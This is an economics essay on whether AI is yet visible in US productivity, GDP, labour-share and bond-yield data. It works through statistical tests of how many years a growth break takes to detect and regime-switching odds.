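The years from 1995 to 2004 are the obvious comparison, because firms were then adopting computers and the internet. Output per hour is now about 16 per cent higher than at the end of 2019. It would be 22 per cent higher if it had grown at the 1995 to 2004 pace, and 11 per cent higher at the slow pace of the previous business cycle. Growth since 2019 has therefore been about halfway between that of a poor period and that of a very good one.

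AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared. The tables in the September release of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that output per hour in the business sector rose by 2.3 per cent a year from early 2024 to mid-2026, hardly faster than over the whole cycle.

People have misread single quarters before. In January 2026, ColoradoBiz reported productivity growth of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, after 4.1 per cent in the second, and economists partly credited AI investment. Growth then fell to about 1 per cent for two quarters. The March release of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, but BLS later cut this first estimate to 1.2 per cent. BLS raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

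TFP would be better evidence of new technology, but CSIS reported TFP growth of 0.07 per cent for the year to early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with output per hour in the business sector, which rose by 3 per cent in the same year. If capital receives 42 per cent of income, capital per hour would have had to grow by about 7 per cent to explain the difference. That is implausibly fast, unless firms also used their existing machines much more intensively. At least one of the two figures is probably a poor guide to the trend.

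### A record low for the labour share

Workers received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, which The Tribune describes as the lowest share since the series began in 1947. BLS must have raised its earlier figures, because in September it had put the second-quarter share at 52.8 per cent. A falling share is one sign to expect if machines are replacing workers across the economy.

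The fall has a simpler explanation, though. The labour share changes roughly as follows:

$$\text{change in labour share}=\text{pay growth}-\text{productivity growth}-\text{price growth}$$

In the year to mid-2026, pay per hour in the business sector rose by 3.5 per cent, productivity by 2.1 per cent and the prices of what businesses produce by 4.7 per cent. The labour share therefore fell by 3.3 per cent, or nearly 2 percentage points. Productivity had grown at the same rate the year before, but prices rose by only 2 per cent and the labour share hardly moved.

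So prices rose faster than pay. One likely reason is the war with Iran, which raised energy prices. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies also rose, by 17.8 per cent over the year. Automation could still be holding down pay, but these figures can't show that. The evidence that it is would be stronger if the share kept falling after inflation settled.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anybody more productive, because companies have to build data centres first. In the national accounts,

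$$\text{GDP}=C+I+G+X-M$$

where $C$ is consumption, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government spending, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million for imported chips. Investment rises by 100 and imports by 60, so GDP rises by 40. That is the part people in the United States produced.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely, depending on whether imports are subtracted. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that, before subtracting imports, investment in data centres, software and information-processing equipment was equal to half of GDP growth in the year to mid-2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board for the first quarter of 2026. After subtracting imports, AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to a growth rate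 of 2.1 per cent. Net imports of computers and their parts alone reduced that contribution by 0.45 points.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. This leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which have to be built in the United States. Still, most of that quarter's 4.3 per cent growth can't have come directly from AI equipment.

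The imports also did not make the economy smaller. GDP accounts subtract foreign-made chips only to remove what they have already included under investment, so an imported chip by itself leaves GDP unchanged. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* overlooks this when it reports an estimate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

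The boom is also not yet unusual for a new technology. According to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2 per cent of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5 per cent over the equivalent period of the 1990s internet boom. The AI increase averages less than 0.2 percentage points a year over six and a half years.

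Some of this investment replaces other investment. The economist Dean Baker points out in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. After falling for decades, computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter. Any boom in which machines do people's work needs many computers, so rising prices are a sign that supply can't yet keep up.

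AI also affects consumption through the stock market. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) says that richer households drove the growth in spending after rising share prices made them wealthier. Baker makes the same point and notes that total wages, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 0.6 per cent in the past year. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stopped growing, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by two thirds of a point.

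To the extent that share prices depend on the profits investors expect from AI, households are already spending money that AI companies have yet to earn. An AI-led fall in share prices was under way by late November. If it continues, this source of growth could reverse even while AI models keep improving.

### What users have gained so far

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI by August 2025. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI, or at least to report using it. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over a recent eight-month period.

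The effect on productivity depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how much each one gains. At the pace in the Census surveys, about 6 per cent of firms start using AI each year. If these firms were of average size and each became 5 per cent more productive, they would add 0.3 percentage points to annual national productivity growth. Adding one point would require a gain of about 17 per cent per firm. Large firms adopt sooner, which makes the total effect bigger. For the faster growth to last after most firms had adopted AI, existing users would have to keep improving.

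Large gains should appear first in software development, since AI is good at programming and companies keep detailed records of it. But the records mostly count intermediate steps, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A developer who submits twice as many pull requests has not necessarily produced twice as much useful software, because somebody has to review the changes and some of them may only fix earlier ones.

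*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. One would expect this pattern if human tasks still limit output.

Even a 30 per cent rise in software releases would add little to the whole economy. Software spending is about 2 per cent of GDP, so if the extra releases were as valuable as earlier ones, they would bring a one-time gain of 0.6 per cent of GDP. Judging by the downloads, they are probably worth less than that. Better software could also help the firms that use it, but that gain would have to show up in their own productivity.

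Company profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

That is disappointing for anyone who expected quick results, but the question is crude because it doesn't measure how much profits rose. A firm whose profits rose by 1 per cent because of AI last year and 10 per cent this year would give the same answer both times. Competition can also force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, in which case output per hour would rise but profits wouldn't.

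### Why AI revenue is a poor basis for forecasts

AI companies' sales are growing far faster than any measure of productivity. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 a news report based on unnamed sources put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

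Together that is about $135 billion, or less than half a per cent of an American economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year. Even this figure overstates AI's share of the economy, because many customers are abroad and revenue includes what the companies pay for computing power and other inputs, which GDP counts only once. But customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it.

Almost any successful new product triples its sales each year when it starts from nearly nothing. Growth slows once the product has reached most of its customers or replaced most of what they used to buy. We therefore learn little about AI by calculating that sales would exceed today's US GDP in just under five years if they kept tripling. Hanson gave the same warning about small, fast-growing activities in general.

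The next couple of years will be more informative. When AI revenue triples from $20 billion, the extra $40 billion is too small to notice in national statistics. Tripling from $135 billion adds $270 billion, or 0.9 per cent of GDP, and tripling again adds another 2.7 per cent. If these sales were new output rather than a replacement for other spending, they would soon be clearly visible in GDP. If revenue grows this fast but GDP growth doesn't speed up, AI is mostly replacing other products and services.

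### How many years it takes to see a break

Suppose productivity growth rises permanently by $\delta$ percentage points, while its random variation from year to year has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. By the usual rule, the rise stands out once it is at least two standard errors, which takes

$$n=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

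years. With a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, a one-point rise takes nine years.

The ten quarters from early 2024 to mid-2026 give a rough check on that figure. In the BLS table for the business sector, quarterly growth over those quarters has a standard deviation of 2.0 points at annual rates. If the quarters are independent, the average of four has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. But those quarters include no recession, and productivity varies more during and after recessions, so 1.5 is a reasonable value for a longer period.

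| Permanent rise in growth | Years needed if $\sigma$ is 1 | Years needed if $\sigma$ is 1.5 | Years for an 80% chance of detection if $\sigma$ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 36 | 73 |
| 1 point | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 points | Less than 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column matters because the simple rule underestimates the years needed. After nine years, a real one-point rise has only an even chance of passing the test, since random variation can make the measured rise smaller than the true one.

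The formula also assumes that we know the old growth rate exactly. If we estimate it from only the twelve years from 2007 to 2019, the formula's result rises from nine years to 36. A longer record would make the estimate more precise, but it puts the old rate at 2.1 per cent instead of 1.5, and against that rate growth has barely risen.

In the data so far, the rate is 2.2 per cent over nearly seven years, compared with 1.5 per cent over twelve. By the same method, the standard error of this 0.7-point difference is 0.7 if $\sigma$ is 1.5, or 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 1. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

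Productivity statistics are therefore nearly useless for testing the lowest forecasts. A rise of 0.1 percentage points, which is more than Acemoglu expects, would take 900 years to detect. The 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel forecast would take 18 years. But a break as large as the one Philippon finds in the 1930s would show within a few years once firms had invested to take advantage of it, and growth of 30 per cent a year would be obvious within a quarter. The figures already show that growth is not explosive now, but a gradual acceleration could have begun without being detectable yet.

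### The odds of a faster regime

Some economists, including some at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, use models that assume productivity growth switches between a slow regime and a fast one. The models estimate the probability that growth is in the fast regime, rather than giving a yes or no answer, and update it with each new figure.

In a simplified version without switching, the odds of the fast regime change by a factor of

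$$\exp\left(\frac{n(h-l)}{\sigma^2}\left(g-\frac{h+l}{2}\right)\right)$$

where $h$ and $l$ are growth in the fast and slow regimes and $g$ is average growth over $n$ years. Growth above the midpoint between the regimes raises the odds, and growth below it lowers them.

If growth averages 1.5 per cent in the slow regime and 3 per cent in the fast one, the midpoint is 2.25 per cent, almost exactly the average since 2019. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, nearly seven years of data therefore move the probability of the fast regime only from 50 to 44 per cent. If the fast regime means growth of 2.5 per cent instead, the same data raise that probability to 65 per cent, so the answer depends more on what counts as fast than on the recent figures.

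A single good quarter raises the probability only a little. The 3.6 per cent reported for the third quarter of 2026 would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent to 56 per cent, and a revision to 4.8 per cent would raise it to 60 per cent instead.

A full model lets the economy switch, so it gives recent years more weight than 2020. It can also include other series, such as pay and consumption, which should rise with productivity if a gain is lasting but may respond much less to a temporary one. At the moment, the evidence from them is mixed. Consumption is growing quickly, but much of that seems to come from share prices. Pay per hour rose by only 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about half as much as productivity.

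Such models can identify only the kinds of regime their builders include. A model with regimes of 1.5 and 3 per cent would classify the start of explosive growth as a run of unusually high years in the 3 per cent regime, unless it also included a faster regime.

### Gains that come late or go uncounted

Optimists can reply that ChatGPT is only four years old and the gains are on their way. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up about eight years later, and the wait was much longer with steam.

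A new technology can make productivity look worse at first. To use it, firms have to reorganise work, train people and clean up their data. This work is a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly count the hours spent on it and not what it creates. As a result, measured productivity dips and later rises by more than the technology alone would explain, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

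If firms move another 1 per cent of all working hours into such preparation each year, measured growth is about one percentage point too low. Firms would now have to be spending about 4 per cent of all hours on it to have hidden a one-point acceleration since late 2022. That is more than an hour and a half a week for every full-time worker, or over four hours for each of the 37 per cent who used AI in 2025. This seems like a lot, though a smaller hidden gain is quite possible.

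Measured growth should catch up when the preparation levels off, so the J-curve can explain a few disappointing years but not a permanent absence of gains. It makes weak early figures less damaging to the optimists' case, but those figures aren't evidence that a boom is coming, since a technology with small benefits would produce them too.

The statistics may also miss improvements in quality. If an AI subscription costs the same as last year but the model is far better, real output should rise, but it will only do so in the statistics if the price index accounts for the improvement. The November revision to software prices shows that choices about how to measure prices can change GDP growth by a few tenths of a percentage point.

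Suppose AI services make up 0.4 per cent of GDP and become three times as good each year without statisticians noticing. Measured growth would then be about 0.4 points too low. But most of the revenue from businesses doesn't add to this error, because a business uses AI to produce something else, and if a better model helps it do so, the gain should appear in what it sells. Only the gains from consumers' own use can go unmeasured in this way. People also got free searches, maps and videos long before 2022, so unmeasured benefits could hide a break only if they have been growing faster than they used to.

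### What bond markets imply

Interest rates could reveal a coming boom before output does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow. Both push interest rates up. In the standard model,

$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, a one-percentage-point increase in expected growth raises the real interest rate by one percentage point.

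The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one point in the past year. Baker writes that most people attribute the bulk of this to AI spending, but he isn't sure, because investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher for longer. They would have good reason to, since consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October, according to Brown. A bond yield includes expected inflation, so the real rate may have risen by less than the yield.

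Heavy borrowing for data centres would raise interest rates even if the data centres turned out to be a waste of money. To show that investors expect faster growth, a researcher would have to look at inflation-protected bonds and separate the effect of demand for loans from the effect of expected higher incomes, which is difficult.

If $\gamma$ is 1, a chance of about one in seven of explosive growth would account for the whole rise. This assumes that growth would jump from 2 to 30 per cent a year in five years' time. Ten years from now, people would then be about 3.4 times as rich as otherwise, and a dollar would be worth about 70 per cent less to them. A one-point rise in the yield makes a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end about 9.5 per cent cheaper, so the probability needed to explain it is $0.095/0.70$.

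This is an estimate of how far investors' beliefs could have moved in a year if nothing else had changed, but several other things did change. Investors probably assign a much smaller chance to explosive growth. They may also be wrong, since they have the same ambiguous productivity figures as everyone else, and a fund manager who invests for a boom ten years away can lose clients' money for years before it arrives.
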